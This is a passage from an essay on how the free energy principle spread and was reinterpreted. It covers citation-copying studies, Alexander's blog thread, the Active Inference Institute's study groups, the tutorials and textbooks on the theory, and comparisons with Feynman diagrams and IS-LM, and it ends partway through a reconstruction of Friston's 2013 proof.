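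Their main example is a physics paper of 1973 by Kosterlitz and Thouless. By late 2002 it had 4,301 citations (N), of which 196 contained misprints (T). Only 45 of the misprints were distinct (D), and the most popular one appeared 78 times. If everyone who made a new misprint had consulted the original and everyone who repeated one had not, the share of readers would be D/T, or 23%. People can also introduce new misprints while copying, so Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled that too and got

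R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) = (45/196) × (4,105/4,256) = 0.22

In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) applied the method to twelve famous papers by physicists. They estimated that between 11% and 58% of citers had read the paper they cited, depending on the paper, and concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of scientific citations.

The evidence for copying is strong, although one step of the original argument is wrong. The first paper puts the odds of accidentally repeating a misprint at one in 10,000 for a four-digit page number with one wrong digit. Only 36 such misprints are possible for any given number, so the odds are nearer one in 36. Even at those odds, chance would produce only about five copies of any particular misprint among 196, and one misprint appeared 78 times.

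The inference from copying to not reading is weaker, because an author can read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from a list. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that nobody can rigorously prove that those who copied a reference didn't read the paper, and appeal to Occam's razor. Their method can also overcount readers, because it counts anyone who took the reference from a trusted source, including someone who pasted it from a database without opening the paper. Reference-management software has made that easy, so the method would probably work badly on recent papers.

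Other estimates of citation copying vary widely. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* describes a check by Broadus, who looked at 148 papers that cited both a renowned book and a work whose title the book had misquoted. Broadus estimated copying at 23%. Hoerman and Nowicke put it at six papers out of seven.

Copying references explains cumulative advantage without assuming that scientists admire the papers they cite. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's model, a scientist writing a paper picks a few earlier papers at random, cites them and copies some of their references. A paper that is in 100 reference lists is then ten times as likely to be copied as one that is in 10. The model reproduces the observed distribution of citations quite well.

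Papers whose citations are often copied are not necessarily bad or obscure. Kosterlitz and Thouless shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Physics for the work described in theirs. The result bears only on how well a citation count measures readership. Nobody appears to have counted misprints in citations of Friston's papers. If the figure of about 20% also held for the 2010 overview, about 1,200 of the 6,171 citing papers listed by Exaly would be by people who had looked it up, and an unknown share of those people would have followed the argument.

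### How chains of citation distort a claim

A copied reference does little harm if the cited paper supports the claim. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced a case where the support was much weaker than it looked. The claim was that the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a wasting disease, produce the protein β-amyloid and are damaged by it. Greenberg mapped 675 citations about this claim among 242 papers. Of the citations to primary data, 94% went to four papers whose data supported the claim, and 6% went to six papers whose data weakened or contradicted it.

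Greenberg named three mechanisms. Citation bias means neglecting papers that go against the claim. Amplification means that more and more papers repeat the claim without adding data. Invention includes turning a hypothesis into a fact purely by citing it as one. An author writes "may", the next author cites this as "does", and later authors cite the second author.

Other researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network built from 51 follow-up studies of surgery to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. An article questioning whether the operation works received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) examines a network of 2,926 documents for claims about water and one of 764 for claims about food. It follows each path of citations to its end and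 counts how often the path stops at a document that gives no source for the number or doesn't contain the claim at all.

But researchers don't always ignore contrary evidence. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* maps research on whether indoor pools cause childhood asthma. A 2011 study by Font-Ribera, which found no added risk of asthma among British children who swam, received 11 of its 12 possible citations, even though five of the six most cited authors in the field worked in one research group.

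Such studies depend on someone judging the purpose of each citation, and the judges often favor one side. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, for example, uses loaded language when it calls its network a "frenzy of mutual citation" among believers. Authors may also have good reasons to leave out a paper, such as poor methods. Researchers tend to choose claims they already suspect, so these cases show how distortion happens but not how common it is.

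Knight, Cordes and Friedman (2022) came closest to a study of this kind for Friston's theory in *The Free Energy Principle & Active Inference*. All three have links to the Active Inference Institute, which promotes work on the framework. They collected 2,894 publications that used either term or had Friston as an author, and examined 237 openly available ones in detail. They also drew a network of citations between publications, but did not analyse it quantitatively.

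Some of their simpler findings are still useful. The number of papers grew roughly exponentially after 2013. The first authors with the most citations per year in the sample were people applying or extending the ideas, such as Philipp Sterzer on psychosis and Robin Carhart-Harris on psychedelics, rather than Friston. But Friston co-authored five of the six papers with the most citations per year, so the framework had spread more to new topics than to independent teams.

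The top paper in that ranking, *A tale of two densities*, is a correction. Knight and colleagues say it explains how the literature had "largely misinterpreted" two basic parts of the theory, the generative model (p, the walker's model in the wood example) and the variational density (q, the walker's belief). If that is right, many authors were already citing the framework while misunderstanding its basic quantities, but this doesn't show that they distorted the evidence in Greenberg's sense. To test for distortion, someone would have to pick a definite claim, such as that every persisting system minimizes free energy, and check whether later papers cite Friston's 2013 "heuristic proof" as a finished one.

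### Whether obscurity attracts citations

Most of the direct evidence suggests that authors do not gain citations by being hard to follow, although in Eriksson's experiment a meaningless equation made research look better to many readers.

In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists* (2012), the biologists Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson studied 649 papers on ecology and evolution published in 1998. Papers received 28% fewer citations for each additional equation per page in the main text. The loss came from papers with little theory of their own, which cited equation-heavy work 35% less for each additional equation per page. Theorists cited long, equation-dense papers somewhat more, but not enough to make up for this loss. Equations in an appendix were not associated with fewer citations.

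Several biologists and mathematicians replied. Andrew Fernandes objected that the data gave no evidence that equations *cause* the neglect. Papers with many equations may be neglected because their subjects are narrower. Nakul Chitnis and Thomas Smith blamed readers' poor mathematical training. Fawcett and Higginson answered that theorists should explain more but need not use fewer equations.

If poor mathematical training were the whole explanation, physics papers dense with equations should not be cited less than others. In *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?* (2015), Jonathan Kollmer, Thorsten Pöschel and Jason Gallas argued from graphs of physics papers that they are not, and that the result in biology was an artefact of plotting. Higginson and Fawcett replied in 2016 that the physicists had done no statistical analysis. They analysed the same physics data and found that papers dense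 with equations did have fewer citations. This makes poor training a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether such papers are harder to read or just interest fewer people.

Jargon shows a similar pattern. For *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers* (2021), Alejandro Martínez and Stefano Mammola analysed over 21,000 papers about caves. Cave research brings together geologists, biologists and archaeologists, who don't share a vocabulary. Papers with more specialist terms in the title and abstract tended to receive fewer citations. This too is a correlation, so it doesn't establish the causal claim in the paper's title.

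These results count against the idea that obscurity helps an ordinary author. They are less informative about famous authors, whose readers may put in extra effort, as in the guru effect. They are also averages over hundreds or thousands of papers, and a framework like Friston's is an outlier. The theory's citations could still fit the general pattern, because the 2010 overview has been cited much more than the more technical 2013 paper. But the overview is three years older and appeared in a more prominent journal, so the comparison is only suggestive.

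Anyone could run a better test by comparing the number of equations with the number of citations across the 237 papers for which Knight and colleagues recorded both. They did not make this comparison themselves. They also noticed that equations in this literature often appear inside figures. If readers skip those equations as easily as they skip an appendix, the penalty that Fawcett and Higginson found might not apply.

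### What happens after a rebuttal

Published criticism does not always correct an inflated citation count. In *Do rebuttals affect future science?* (2011), Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn, fisheries scientists at the University of Washington, studied seven high-profile papers that had drawn formal rebuttals and read the later papers that cited them. The originals had 17 times as many citations as the rebuttals, and their yearly citations did not fall after the rebuttals came out.

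Of the papers that cited an original without mentioning its rebuttal, 95% accepted the original's thesis. Authors who did cite a rebuttal were on average neutral about the original. The rebuttals may have persuaded people who read them, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to look for rebuttals. Of these authors, 8% thought the rebuttal agreed with the paper it criticized. Overall, only 5% of citations to the originals were critical.

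Seven papers is a small sample, and without a comparison group we can't know how citations would have grown if nobody had objected. Paul von Hippel's *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022) has a better comparison. It followed 98 psychology papers from 2008 that other researchers tried to replicate. A failed replication reduced a paper's citations by only 5–9% relative to a successful one, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original also cited the replication attempt. This may be partly because some authors copy references from lists compiled before the replication attempt was published.

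No comparable study of the free energy principle seems to exist. Citations of the 2010 overview kept rising after detailed criticism of the mathematics appeared in 2021, but this is poor evidence that the criticism failed. Most of the criticism concerned the later, general version of the theory, so a psychiatrist who cites the overview for its account of the brain may have had no reason to stop.

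## What journal clubs, blogs and study groups do

Most readers who give up on a paper say nothing, but some who could not follow the free energy principle said so publicly. Their confusion became a published anecdote, then a running joke and a long public argument. Other readers organized study groups.

### Confusion in public

Peter Freed, a psychiatrist, led the Columbia journal club that failed to understand Friston's 2010 overview, and he described the attempt in *Neuropsychoanalysis* (Freed, 2010). The group included three statisticians, two physicists, a physical chemist and a nuclear physicist, and its members together held well over $10 million in US government research grants. Freed then discussed the paper with a physicist at Princeton, a neurophysiologist at Stanford and a neurobiologist at Cold Spring Harbor, but these discussions didn't help him understand it either.

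A gap in training is less likely to explain the confusion of a whole group with this much knowledge of statistics and physics than the confusion of a single reader. But perhaps no single member knew both the statistics and the neuroscience, and 90 minutes is very little time to learn variational inference from an overview. The episode is good evidence that the paper was not clear enough for capable readers to understand in one sitting, but it doesn't show whether they could have followed it in a month.

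People passed the theory on even when they did not understand it. Freed's article reviewed five papers for readers interested in psychoanalysis, four of which Friston wrote or co-wrote. In *Pfeffer Center Meeting*, the field's association, NPSA, also advertised a free public reading in New York of the 2010 overview.

Someone then started a parody Twitter account, and readers shared memes about Markov blankets. These jokes made it easier for people to admit they didn't understand the theory. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who later retold Freed's story, wrote that he had felt bad about not understanding Friston until he found out how many others didn't either.

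Alexander's post, from March 2018, is unusually open about why a baffled reader carries on. He mentioned Friston's citations, the brain-imaging methods, a prize, a lucid autobiographical essay and the amount of interesting neuroscience that Friston had a hand in. In Sperber's terms these are all external reasons. To work out what the theory said, he relied on an interview with Friston, other people's blogs and a few neuroscientists who claimed to understand part of it. He came away with four meanings of "free energy minimization":

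- a particular method for approximating Bayes' rule
- any attempt to approximate Bayes' rule well, by whatever method
- the claim that reducing uncertainty is the only basic human motive
- a formal description of how living things keep themselves within survivable limits

He had hoped that some science journalist would explain the theory properly, and he ended by asking for help. *Wired* magazine published a profile of Friston later that year. Introducing a podcast conversation with Friston, Andrea Hiott mentions that the profile called him a genius and adds that many people find his work mysterious.

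### What the comment threads rebuilt

Hundreds of people could read the replies to Alexander's post, on his blog and on a forum that carried a copy. Many commenters tried to piece the theory together. They often discussed the dark room problem: if organisms minimize surprise, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there?

Some commenters answered that a dark room hides whatever is going on outside, so uncertainty grows. Others said that animals have evolved to expect food and company, and the room would violate that expectation. A third answer was that the brain seeks the act of reducing uncertainty, so it needs a supply of uncertain things. A fourth was that hunger and thirst are themselves surprising signals from the body. Each answer sounds reasonable, but they differ on what the brain is minimizing. One reader pointed this out about a version of the first answer, and its author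 agreed that the meaning of "minimizing prediction error" changes radically with the modelling assumptions. The commenters did not settle which of these possible theories was Friston's.

Another reader had questioned Friston after a guest lecture, then spent several days trying to apply the papers to a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler has to learn which of several slot machines pays best. He complained that few papers had concrete examples, that those with examples often skipped important mathematics, and that different papers used different models. He also could not find code for Friston's game-playing simulations. He leaned towards thinking the theory had no substance, but offered to look again if someone produced a working Python solution to a standard problem like the bandit.

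The threads were most useful on small, specific questions. Alexander asked how a probability distribution could represent a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. One commenter suggested making each possible world's probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that every extra paperclip makes a world, say, 10% more probable. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected log probability then also picks the one with the highest expected value.

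Someone objected with a counterexample in which action A leads to state 0 with probability 0.99 and action B leads to it with probability 0.5. If state 0 has a value of 1 and state 1 has a value of 0, the preferred distribution is 0.731 for state 0 and 0.269 for state 1.

| Measure | Action A | Action B | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | 0.99 | 0.50 | A |
| Expected log probability of the outcome under the preferred distribution | −0.323 | −0.813 | A |
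| The same with the two distributions swapped | −1.246 | −0.693 | B |
| Divergence of the outcomes from the preferred distribution (lower is better) | 0.267 | 0.120 | B |

The original claim was about the second row and was correct. The objector used the third row. The first commenter then conceded that the proposal favoured actions with unpredictable results, which is true of the fourth row but not of the quantity in the claim. Both clearly knew the subject, yet they left a correct two-line argument looking wrong. Friston's papers contain many quantities as similar as these, so a reader of such a discussion still has to redo the calculation.

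Commenters also disagreed about what kind of theory they were reading. One found definite claims about the brain in a short 2009 article by Friston, such as that each step of learning reduces a particular divergence, but no reasons given to believe them. Eli Sennesh, a doctoral student who did much of the explaining, replied that it was better to treat the theory as a language for writing models than to take Friston "at 110% of his word". Sennesh compared it to a programming language, whose grammar doesn't teach anyone how a particular computer game works. The critic was judging the hypothesis about the brain and Sennesh was defending the modelling method, so both could be right.

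### From a discussion to an institute

Comment threads lose their readers within weeks. Study groups last longer, and two now regularly help spread the theory.

Friston's research group holds its Theoretical Neurobiology meetings once or twice a week and puts recordings on YouTube, according to the Active Inference Institute's *November 2025 Newsletter* (2025). Outsiders can join. In the Institute's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026), a speaker thanks Friston for engaging with their talk on machine consciousness at one of these meetings.

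The Active Inference Institute is a separate non-profit that grew out of an online team formed in 2020. In a description of itself, the Active Inference Institute (2024) reports that volunteers do all its work, that it had received less than $5,000 in small donations, and that its server on the chat platform Discord had over 1,000 people. Friston is one of its five legal members and has sat on its scientific advisory board. The institute hopes that people will one day use the term "active inference" as widely as "machine learning".

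The Active Inference Institute started a textbook group in May 2022 with the book that Parr, Pezzulo and Friston had published that year. Each cohort reads up to chapter 5, then returns for the rest. The Institute welcomes people of any background and gives each of them a personal space in a shared online document, where participants and facilitators keep notes on every chapter. It promises "no wrong answers or incorrect questions". People who finished with the first cohort could come back as learning assistants for later ones.

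| Date | State of the textbook group |
| --- | --- |
| May 2022 | First cohort starts |
| December 2022 | First cohort has finished; third about to start |
| April 2025 | Seventh cohort finishes; eighth has read five chapters |
| September 2025 | Eighth cohort finishing; ninth completing the first five chapters |
| April 2026 | A new group starts on a different textbook, by Sanjeev Namjoshi |
| June 2026 | The new group is meeting weekly |

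The slides for the Institute's *Quarterly Roundtable #4 in 2022* (2022) put participation at about 50 people "with at least some activity" but don't give the number who finished. Neither does the Institute's *April 2025 Newsletter* (2025) or its *September 2025 Newsletter* (2025), which report only how far each cohort had read. In April 2026 the group switched to Namjoshi's book, which is written for engineers, and held the first meeting on it on the 21st, according to the Institute's *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

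Nine cohorts in a little over three years show that people kept signing up and volunteers kept helping them, but not that anybody understood the theory better at the end. To measure that, someone would have to test participants before and after, ideally on a paper the group had not discussed.

### Fluency and checking

There is good reason to expect groups to help. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser and found that none had succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one. Experts leave details out of their papers because they no longer notice them or don't know that the details matter.

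The same is probably true of reading equations. Sennesh suggested asking three questions about any paper of this kind. What is the model, and which of its variables can the agent observe? What method of inference does it use? Which predictions does the agent revise, and which does it make true by acting? Sennesh also described the form of equation in which readers can usually find the answer to the last question. Friston's papers rarely offer such advice, and Sennesh could give it only after two years of reading them and the wider statistical literature. A study group can pass it on in an evening. The group also gives people a deadline for reading chapter 4, which may matter as much as anything they learn in the group.

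Collins later distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work as its practitioners do without being able to do it. The distinction helps in judging what members gain. Collins had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, and in a test published in 2006, he and one of those physicists each answered a set of technical questions. Nine other specialists compared the answers. Seven could not tell which were the physicist's, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

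So someone can be fluent enough to satisfy experts without being able to do the research. Collins considers this fluency real and useful, since a good deal of refereeing and interdisciplinary work depends on it. He thinks that acquiring it takes long immersion in conversation with people who do the research, and that reading is not enough. Friston's weekly meetings come closer to that kind of immersion than a textbook group in which recent learners help new ones.

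Fluency is even harder to interpret when the framework is opaque. The physicists judging Collins largely agreed on what their field's claims were, but Friston's readers don't agree on what his are, so a member who sounds fluent to one group may sound confused to another.

Groups also lose the people who might disagree. People who find the argument unconvincing by chapter 3 have little reason to come back for chapter 4, and those who stay help teach the next cohort. After several cohorts, members may agree closely on what the theory means, as in Fish's classroom, partly because people who read it differently have left. One member of the fifth cohort recommended the group online as very useful. That may well be true, but people who had dropped out were unlikely to post about it.

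A welcoming atmosphere makes the problem worse in one respect. A rule of "no wrong answers" is kind to beginners and probably prompts more questions, but a derivation can be wrong, and a group needs some occasion when members are expected to say so. The Active Inference Institute's newsletters are similarly inclusive. In June 2026, the same run of updates listed both a *Nature Communications* paper by the self-driving car company Waymo, on how human drivers avoid collisions, and a framework posted to an open repository, whose creator claims to have derived a "Will-Pacemaker singularity". Both use the vocabulary of active inference. A newsletter has no duty to referee its contents, but this one doesn't help newcomers tell the two apart.

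There are exceptions. In late 2025 the Institute scheduled a talk comparing the free energy principle with perceptual control theory, an older rival. Some members also go on to build models. Two interns developed an active inference model for steering a drone, tested it in a flight simulator and had a poster accepted at the field's annual workshop. The simulator tested their equations, since serious errors would probably have made the drone crash. By late 2022 there was also a Python package for active inference, pymdp, which was the general kind of tool the frustrated bandit reader had asked for, and the Institute hosted a livestream with two of its developers. This work shows contributory expertise only in building models, so it is not evidence for the general principle.

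No study group is known to have uncovered an error in the published mathematics of the free energy principle. Researchers documented the known errors by working through the derivations themselves and publishing the results. The clearest contribution by a reading group is the set of questions that led to the footnotes in Friston and colleagues' 2022 paper. Those questions made the text clearer, but there is no record that they corrected an error. Some corrections may still have begun with a question at one of Friston's weekly meetings. Many of the recordings are public, but nobody seems to have checked them for this.

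## How tutorials and textbooks change what they explain

Members of the study groups mostly read textbooks about the free energy principle instead of Friston's papers. Anyone who explains an opaque framework has to make decisions that the original texts leave open, such as settling on one set of symbols and one version of the theory. Explainers also usually add examples and code, and they tend to drop steps that they can't justify or don't need. The result is easier to follow, but it may no longer be the same theory.

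### Five explanations of the free energy principle

Researchers have explained the principle at length in at least five texts. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) covers only those two topics, and *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) adds action. Millidge and colleagues wrote a walkthrough of the general argument in 2021. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston published a textbook, *Active Inference*, in 2022, and in March 2026 MIT Press published *Fundamentals of Active Inference*, a 644-page textbook for engineers by Sanjeev Namjoshi.

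| Text | What it teaches | What readers can try | General claim about all persisting systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bogacz | Brain hypothesis: perception and learning | Exercises with Matlab code | Left out |
| Buckley and colleagues | Brain hypothesis, with action | A simulated agent | Mentioned but not assessed |
| Millidge and colleagues | The general claim | A derivation, step by step | Supported in the main text, questioned in an appendix |
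| Parr, Pezzulo and Friston | Active inference as a way of building models | A recipe for designing models | Outlined, with the physics left to Friston's 2019 monograph |
| Namjoshi | Active inference for engineers | Worked examples and simulations | No proof |

Bogacz's main example is an animal that guesses the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. The light intensity is the square of the size, plus noise. The animal expects a size of 3 and observes an intensity of 2, and each has a variance of 1. To find the most likely size, φ, the animal starts from a guess and keeps moving it in proportion to

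(3 − φ) + 2φ(2 − φ²)

until this reaches zero, at about φ = 1.6. The first term pulls the guess towards the size the animal expected, and the second pulls it towards a size that fits the light. Bogacz then shows how a few neuron-like units could do the calculation.

Anyone can repeat this calculation on paper and find a slip in how Bogacz describes the result. Bogacz writes that the answer lies between the size suggested by the light, given as 2, and the expected size of 3, but the answer is 1.6. An intensity of 2 suggests a size of √2, or about 1.4, so the answer does lie between the suggested and expected sizes. The slip doesn't affect the calculation.

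Bogacz also changed the theory in places. In the tutorial, the animal estimates a single size instead of a spread of probabilities, and F stands for the negative of free energy, so the animal maximizes it. Bogacz also redesigned the circuit, because some synapses in Friston's earlier model would need information from elsewhere in the network to adjust. But Bogacz stays close to Friston's notation, flags the departures and prints the original model in an appendix, so readers can compare the two.

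Buckley and colleagues introduced their own names, the R-density for the belief and the G-density for the model. They reviewed a single implementation of the theory, in which the belief is a bell curve and brain activity encodes its mean. They also built their own agent, which acts to stay at a preferred temperature, because they thought the ready-made software behind earlier simulations had made the theory harder to understand. They identified several easily missed assumptions, but these concern one proposal about the brain. They stated that they were not trying to settle the broader claims.

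The 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston offers two routes to active inference. The "low road" starts from the idea that the brain does Bayesian inference, and the "high road" starts from the need of living things to stay alive. Both end with the minimization of free energy. Readers who take the low road can build models without accepting anything about Markov blankets or steady states. The 22 pages on the high road sketch the general argument, but readers who want to check it still need the monograph that so many found unreadable. In a separate note, Friston admits that he wrote little of the textbook because it called for "a crisp and clear writing style that is beyond me".

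The two roads also give "surprise" different meanings. On the low road, an observer is surprised when an object they took for an apple jumps like a frog, because they predicted otherwise. On the high road, a fish out of water is in a surprising state because it lacks what it needs to survive. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston connect the two meanings by giving every creature's model an "optimism bias", so that the creature treats the states it needs as likely.

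Lars-Gunnar Lundh, a psychologist at Lund University, turned to the textbook to learn about the theory and had trouble at this point. In *Book review*, Lundh (2026) reports difficulty following the reasoning about optimism and doubts that a bacterium can have beliefs about what is likely. Mann and colleagues had already said that using one distribution for both purposes needs justifying, so the textbook carried the gap over from the original papers.

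Lundh then chose the version most useful to psychologists, in which people minimize the discrepancies they experience between their model and the world, and tentatively applied it to cognitive dissonance, placebo effects and psychotherapy. The textbook describes the aim of perception and action as reducing the discrepancy between model and world, but only "as a first approximation", and in its account people need not experience the discrepancy. Although Lundh read the book carefully and quoted it at length, the theory Lundh took from it differs from Friston's.

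The publisher describes Namjoshi's book as "free of proofs, lemmas, and theorems", and Friston calls it an encyclopedic resource on Penguin Random House's page for the book. Leaving out proofs suits engineers, who can test a simulated agent by running it, but the general claim about persisting systems depends on a proof. According to the interview notes *Sanjeev Namjoshi Questions Notes*, Namjoshi is writing a second book on Bayesian mechanics, the mathematics behind that claim. For now, a newcomer can become skilled at active inference from the two textbooks without checking the argument for it.

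### Whether explaining finds errors

Writing out a derivation in full should expose its weak points, because the explainer has to justify each line. For example, at one step in the walkthrough, Millidge and colleagues want the external states to move, on average, according to their own surprisal alone, but an extra term couples those states to the blanket. They remove it by assuming that the coupling is zero, and they say so. They present the principle "in its best possible light" in the main text and leave a detailed discussion of such assumptions to the appendix.

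Millidge and Buckley also published a mathematical critique with Miguel Aguilera and Alec Tschantz. They posted it in May 2021, some months before the walkthrough, which cites it. Buckley's 2017 tutorial came earlier but dealt with the brain hypothesis. Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), has a chapter structured much like the walkthrough, including a section on the assumptions. These dates don't fit neatly with the idea that explaining the theory turned them into critics. The explaining and the criticism probably grew out of the same work, though the dates alone can't establish this.

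The flaws explainers can find also depend on which version of a theory they explain. Bogacz noticed that Friston's circuit required more of its synapses than they could plausibly do. But the tutorial never goes through the argument about persisting systems, so Bogacz had no occasion to notice a gap in it.

A reader who finds a gap may also try to fill it rather than criticize the theory. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), Lancelot Da Costa recalls hearing about the principle from a friend while studying mathematics at Cambridge, and finding it extremely exciting without understanding it. After a year of working with Friston, Da Costa decided it was a physicist's intuition that still lacked rigorous foundations, and then spent a doctorate trying to supply them, with Friston as one of two supervisors.

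Explanations also add errors. MIT Press' *Active Inference Book Post-Publication Corrections* lists 18 for the 2022 textbook. One box had "maximisation" of expected free energy instead of "minimisation". In the main figure on Markov blankets, two symbols were swapped, so that external states acted directly on active states and internal states on sensory ones. In the example of the walker in the wood, this would mean that the bear moves the walker's muscles. The walkthrough also lacks a minus sign in the line that splits free energy into accuracy and complexity. For a walker with the correct belief, that line gives −0.907 nats instead of 1.309. Readers can correct all of these errors from the surrounding text, and none of them affects whether the general claim is true.

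### Feynman's diagrams

Physicists had a similar problem with Richard Feynman's work in 1948 and largely solved it within a few years. In quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how electrons and light interact, physicists calculate a result as a series of successively smaller corrections. The algebra for each further correction was long and easy to get wrong. Feynman drew a small picture for each term, with lines for particles and a junction wherever an electron emits or absorbs light, and he had rules for turning each picture into an integral.

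Feynman presented this approach in spring 1948 at a meeting in the Pocono Mountains of Pennsylvania, to an audience that included Niels Bohr and Paul Dirac. The listeners were baffled and kept interrupting, according to the historian David Kaiser's *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005). They couldn't see where the rules came from or whether they respected basic principles. Bohr objected that quantum mechanics doesn't allow particles to have the definite paths Feynman seemed to be drawing.

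Freeman Dyson, a 24-year-old graduate student, knew Feynman's method from long conversations with him and Julian Schwinger's more orthodox method from Schwinger's lectures at a summer school. In a paper published in early 1949, Dyson derived Feynman's rules from the kind of field theory Schwinger used and showed that the two methods were equivalent. Feynman's own main papers on the diagrams appeared several months later.

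Physicists could check Dyson's derivation line by line, and they could also calculate the same quantity by both methods. In his Nobel lecture, Feynman recalled meeting Murray Slotnick, who had spent six months calculating how electrons scatter off neutrons in the case of no deflection. Feynman did the calculation for any angle of deflection in an evening. When he set the deflection to zero, his answer matched Slotnick's.

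Few people learned to use Feynman's diagrams from papers alone, even after a derivation was published. Dyson coached a group of young postdocs at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who then took jobs elsewhere and taught their new colleagues and students. Kaiser found that most of the early American users had been in contact with Feynman, Dyson or someone who had learned from them. Soviet physicists adopted the diagrams more slowly because the Cold War cut them off from such contact. Collins found much the same among the laser builders.

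The diagrams changed as they spread. Feynman thought of them as pictures of what particles do, while Dyson treated them as a way to keep track of terms in an equation. By the early 1960s, Geoffrey Chew at Berkeley was using them in a programme he hoped would replace the field theory that Dyson had derived them from. Disagreements about what the diagrams meant did little harm to everyday work, because physicists who followed the standard rules got the same numbers.

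### Keynes and Hicks's diagram

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes argued that an economy can get stuck with high unemployment because total spending is too low. Many economists found the book hard to understand. Paul Samuelson, who later wrote the best-known textbook of Keynesian economics, recalled in 1946 that for a year or more nobody in Cambridge, Massachusetts, really knew what it was about. He suspected that Keynes himself had not fully understood his own analysis until other economists turned it into mathematical models.

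The most influential of these models came from John Hicks's 1937 article "Mr. Keynes and the 'Classics'". Hicks reduced the argument to two curves, which economists now call IS and LM. The IS curve shows the combinations of income and interest rate at which saving equals investment. The LM curve shows the combinations at which people want to hold exactly the amount of money in circulation. Both conditions hold only where the curves cross.

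Here is an example with invented numbers. Consumers spend 20 plus 0.8 of income Y, and firms invest 40 − 2i when the interest rate is i per cent. Income must equal total spending, which gives Y = 300 − 10i. People want to hold 0.5Y − 10i in money, and 120 is in circulation, which gives Y = 240 + 20i. The lines cross at an interest rate of 2% and an income of 280. Then firms lose confidence in the future:

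| Situation | Interest rate | Income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 2% | 280 |
| Firms invest 6 less at every interest rate | 1% | 260 |
| People also want to hold 15 more in money | 2% | 250 |

In the second row only the IS line moves, and the lower interest rate softens the fall in income. In the third row both lines move and nothing softens the fall. The diagram can represent either case, but it doesn't show why the two changes should happen together. Critics such as Joan Robinson and Hyman Minsky thought this connection was Keynes's main point. People can't calculate the odds of events many years away, so their confidence is fragile, and when it fails they invest less and also hold on to cash. Keynes had stressed this kind of uncertainty in a 1937 article. In 1968 the economist Axel Leijonhufvud wrote a book on the difference between Keynesian economics and the economics of Keynes.

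Keynes's own reaction gives these critics little support, since he wrote to Hicks in 1937 that he had next to nothing to say in criticism. Hicks later became less satisfied with the diagram than Keynes had been. In "IS-LM: An Explanation", published around the end of 1980, he called it a classroom gadget. He now thought it worked only if expectations stayed fixed over the period it described, an assumption that is hard to reconcile with a theory in which people hold money because they are uncertain.

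By then generations of students had learned Keynes through the diagram, with the help of textbooks and the American economist Alvin Hansen. Economists refined it, estimated it from data and argued about it, and most didn't need to go back to the book.

### Checking an explanation against the original

Physicists could use calculations to check Dyson's paper against the work it explained, but economists had no such test for Hicks's diagram. Readers can check an explanation if they know which of its terms correspond to which in the original, where the two differ, and at least one result that both should give. Feynman's rules and Schwinger's method both produced numbers, so a mistake by Dyson would have shown up as a disagreement between them. Keynes's book has some equations but not a complete system, so no calculation could show whether Hicks had captured the argument. Economists could only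 argue about passages in the book, and in practice they used the diagram instead.

Hicks's model may well be better than the Keynes theory it replaced. Economists could judge its predictions on their own merits, and Keynes's reputation is no reason to trust the model. But the model's success doesn't confirm the theory in Keynes's book.

Bogacz's tutorial includes the original model in an appendix, so readers can check the explanation against it. They can only partly do this with the walkthrough by Millidge and colleagues. It follows the order of Friston's 2019 monograph, so readers can compare the two side by side, but wherever the monograph isn't rigorous, Millidge and colleagues have to decide what it should have said. The two textbooks mostly replace the original papers, which is reasonable for people who only want to build models.

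Da Costa's thesis is harder to classify. Earlier versions of the theory defined a Markov blanket over a system's states at a single time. Da Costa now thinks the proper definition is over whole paths through time. According to the "sparse coupling conjecture", a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states in systems that are large and nonlinear enough. Researchers have proved this only in part, so a theorem about one kind of blanket doesn't automatically hold for the other.

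The chapter that uses the new definition adapts the 2022 paper by Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, so Friston has adopted the change too. Keynes's book stayed the same while economists argued over Hicks's diagram, but the free energy principle has itself changed. Anyone checking an explanation of it first has to find out which year's version it explains.

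## Published errors in the mathematics and the authors' replies

The 2013 version of the free energy principle is the easiest to check, because Friston stated a lemma and offered a proof in *Life as we know it*. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, rewrote the argument as six steps and found that three of them fail. They had posted a first draft in January 2020, more than six years after Friston's paper. Their counterexamples are linear equations in four variables, which are standard material for a physicist, so the delay probably came more from working out what the paper claimed than from the mathematics.

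### The 2013 argument in six steps

Like the later version, the 2013 argument starts from a noisy system at steady state. External variables do not push directly on active or internal ones, and internal variables do not push directly on external or sensory ones. As Biehl and colleagues reconstruct it, the proof then goes like this:

1. Write the flow in terms of the slope of the surprisal of the whole system's state, as a slide plus a circulating part, which physicists call solenoidal.
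2. Simplify this for the internal and active variables, so that each set moves only according to the slope in its own direction.
3. Claim that there is a belief about the external variables, fixed by the internal variables, such that the internal and active variables also slide down the free energy of that belief. This is the free energy lemma.
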